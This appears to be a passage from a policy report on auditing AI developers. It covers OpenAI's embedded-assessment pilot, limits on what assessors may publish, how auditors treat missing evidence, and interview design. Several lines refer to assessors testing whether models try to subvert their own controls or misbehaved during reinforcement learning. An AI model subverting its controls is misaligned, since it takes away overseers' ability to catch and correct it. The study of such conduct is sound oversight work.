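An audit firm can also separate its teams. A small inner team sees the developer's secrets and passes only its findings to the colleagues who write the report, and a different team works for the developer's rivals. If the inner team misunderstands a log, the colleagues writing the report have no way to notice. In Illinois the lead auditor signs the report, so he or she would be wise to join the inner team for any evidence that could change the result.

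In a secure computing environment, the weights and data stay on protected machines and the auditor sends in tests. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors can use some gray-box and even white-box methods this way without holding the weights. With secure enclaves, all parties still have to be online at the same time. Because the auditor can only submit approved tests and can't browse the files, they probably won't come across problems they weren't looking for. They also can't tell from the results whether the developer loaded all the data.

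In the fourth arrangement, the developer's engineer runs the auditor's searches while the auditor watches. Suppose the auditor is looking for 500 hazardous biology papers in the training files and the search finds none. The papers may be absent, or the engineer's tool may be broken or pointed at the wrong folder. The auditor should therefore mix in 20 ordinary papers already traced to those files. If the search finds all 20, it was probably working, but it still can't reveal training files that the developer never connected to the search tool.

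### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. TecnoAndroid noted in November that Anthropic had the idea first but OpenAI seemed to be the first to put it into practice. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

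| Assessor | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data and reinforcement-learning records; monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; probably its monitors later | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run |
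| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models and their reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. METR will set its own priorities within the time and access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting models' internal activity, will instead share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement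 looked a lot like contract work.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

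OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

### What the assessors may publish

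Apollo will publish two reports. According to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers could therefore learn that Apollo found a problem and that the evidence for it was removed at OpenAI's request.

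The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's log, it can publish the finding. If it can't see the log, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, which would turn the engineer's account into a statement by management. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish a finding when an employee's account is the only evidence.

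Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results on such models. That restriction is awkward because internal use is one of the risks an Illinois framework has to address. The committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it.

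These terms are better than some that assessors accepted earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR needed each participating company's approval to disclose that company's non-public information. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. After the summer review of the monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. CNA notes that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

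OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but an auditor would still have to report that the flaw had existed during the audit period.

### The argument over employee-level access

Few dispute that the pilot falls short of Altman's September promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step toward broader access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord and, he noted, did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. He also reports that former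 OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access could matter a great deal to an auditor. Before the Hugging Face breach, responders knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not. An investigator trying to establish who knew what, and when, would start with internal messages, because interviews months later are a poor substitute even if everyone tries to be accurate.

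*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms and kept the final say over much of what they can investigate. The article compares METR's assessment with the proposal METR published in October, which was meant to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Under that proposal, evaluators would ideally see as much of the company's code and computing systems as one of its own researchers working on the same subject, including training code and simulation tools. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment would be less expansive.

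OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to interview people who are not on the approved list.

A narrow scope has some merit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, itself proposed building assessments around particular safety claims that evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Six people with four months may learn more by testing four well-chosen claims than by exploring a company of thousands freely. But narrowing the scope is justified only if the assessor can follow the evidence on each claim wherever it leads. If Apollo is testing whether models attempted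 subversion during internal use, and the employees who discussed this are not on the interview list, the restriction limits what Apollo can find out about the claim.

An Illinois auditor will have less choice of subject than these assessors, because the audit must cover all of Section 10. The auditor will also have a statutory right to materials, which none of the four has. Developers or auditors would be wrong to treat the pilot's terms as the normal level of access for a legally required audit.

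### What an auditor does about missing evidence

For scope limitations, an AI safety auditor could borrow from two financial auditing standards, International Standard on Auditing 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people approve every copy of its weights. It keeps the weights on a main cluster and a backup cluster, and refuses to show the auditor the backup cluster's session logs for March and April. The auditor has four options:

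| Option | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Find another source | "We compared the cloud provider's record of large transfers with the approvals." |
| Narrow the conclusion | "On the main cluster, two people approved every copy we tested." |
| Qualify the conclusion | "Except for the backup cluster in March and April, where we could not obtain logs, the control operated effectively." |
| Decline to conclude | "We could not obtain enough evidence to say whether the control operated effectively." |

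The first option is best if the other source is good enough. The cloud provider's record would show a 2-terabyte copy leaving the backup cluster, but it might not show a copy between two machines inside the cluster.

Narrowing the conclusion is the easiest option to abuse. The sentence in the table is true, but a reader might not notice that it leaves out the backup cluster. A qualified conclusion is more honest because it states the gap in the same sentence as the favorable finding. An Illinois auditor could narrow the finding on a particular control but could not drop part of Section 10 from the audit.

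Under ISA 705, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion if the possible effects of what the evidence might have revealed are material but confined. If the possible effects are also pervasive, roughly meaning that they could affect much of the accounts or something fundamental to understanding them, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. A gap of two months in the logs from a backup cluster might justify a qualification, but if a year of logs were missing from every cluster, the auditor would have to issue a disclaimer because no evidence would be left to support a conclusion about who copied the weights.

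A disclaimer is different from an adverse opinion, which an auditor gives when sufficient evidence shows serious and widespread errors. The developer's refusal to provide the logs doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights without approval.

The auditor's response also depends on who caused the gap. If a fire destroyed the logs, the auditor looks for other evidence and judges what is left. If management refuses to hand them over, under ISA 705 the auditor should ask management to reconsider, then raise the refusal with those who oversee management, usually the board. If the auditor still can't get enough evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

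In Illinois, either step would put pressure on the developer, because failing to have an audit is a violation. No court or regulator has decided whether a report with no conclusion on whether the developer substantially complied would satisfy the Act. Before signing the contract, the auditor could get a list of the records the developer intends to restrict. If those restrictions would make a conclusion impossible, refusing the work then is much easier than resigning in November.

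The European Union has written some of these rules into law for another industry. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must also give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral or written questions. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who could not examine something, or could not reach an opinion on it, must explain why in the report.

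In Europe, a platform that removes confidential material from the published version of a report must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for the removal, so they can compare the two versions. Illinois officials who request a report under Section 10(d) get only the redacted copy, and could have trouble judging whether the developer's redactions hide a trade secret or a failure.

### Payment by the audited company

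The Illinois Act bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. This can affect the evidence even when the auditor isn't corrupt. When a developer says that a log is too sensitive to share, the auditor has to decide whether to accept a summary or spend another three weeks arguing. An auditor that wants to keep a contract worth $1 million a year has a reason to accept the summary.

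Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Forgoing payment removes one source of pressure, but an assessor also needs access, which the company controls. OpenAI will decide on Transluce's requests during the pilot, and the two have not settled the details of the larger assessment planned for 2027. A harsh report could make those details harder to negotiate. Publishing the list of refused requests helps because outsiders can then see whether the company refuses more requests after criticism.

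Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good independently. That speaks well of Goodfire, but an assessor whose owners might one day sell to the company it examines has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that company. The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer would rule out ownership, but it is less clear whether it would cover talks about a possible sale.

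Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the developer pay for audits at their higher assurance levels. In Illinois, where the developer pays, a list of what the auditor requested but didn't receive would be one of the more useful parts of the audit report.

### Whether staff will speak

Employees often know about failures that left no record. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. How well interviews work depends on who chooses the employees and what those employees expect to happen to them afterwards.

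Suppose 200 people work on testing and releasing models, and ten of them know that one release skipped its safety review. An auditor who interviews 30 of the 200 at random has an 81 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If each of the ten has only an even chance of mentioning the release when interviewed, the auditor's chance of hearing about it falls to about 55 per cent. If the developer picks the 30, that chance could be zero, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Managers tend to nominate articulate people who know the official procedure well, and these may be the people least likely to have seen it fail.

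An approved list also makes it harder to protect a source. If OpenAI lets an assessor talk to eight people about a monitor, and the report then criticizes the monitor in detail, their managers may well guess who complained, and employees can foresee this. If an employee isn't on the list, the company will hear about the approach before any real conversation starts, which is likely to discourage anyone with a complaint about their own manager.

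An auditor can reduce these problems by drawing names from the full staff list, holding interviews in private and asking everyone the same questions, so that a single answer doesn't stand out. Interviewing more people than necessary helps for the same reason. The auditor should then look for a record that confirms what an employee said and cite that record in the report. If the employee says that a release went out on a Friday without a review, the auditor can ask for the approvals of every release that month without revealing which one prompted the request.
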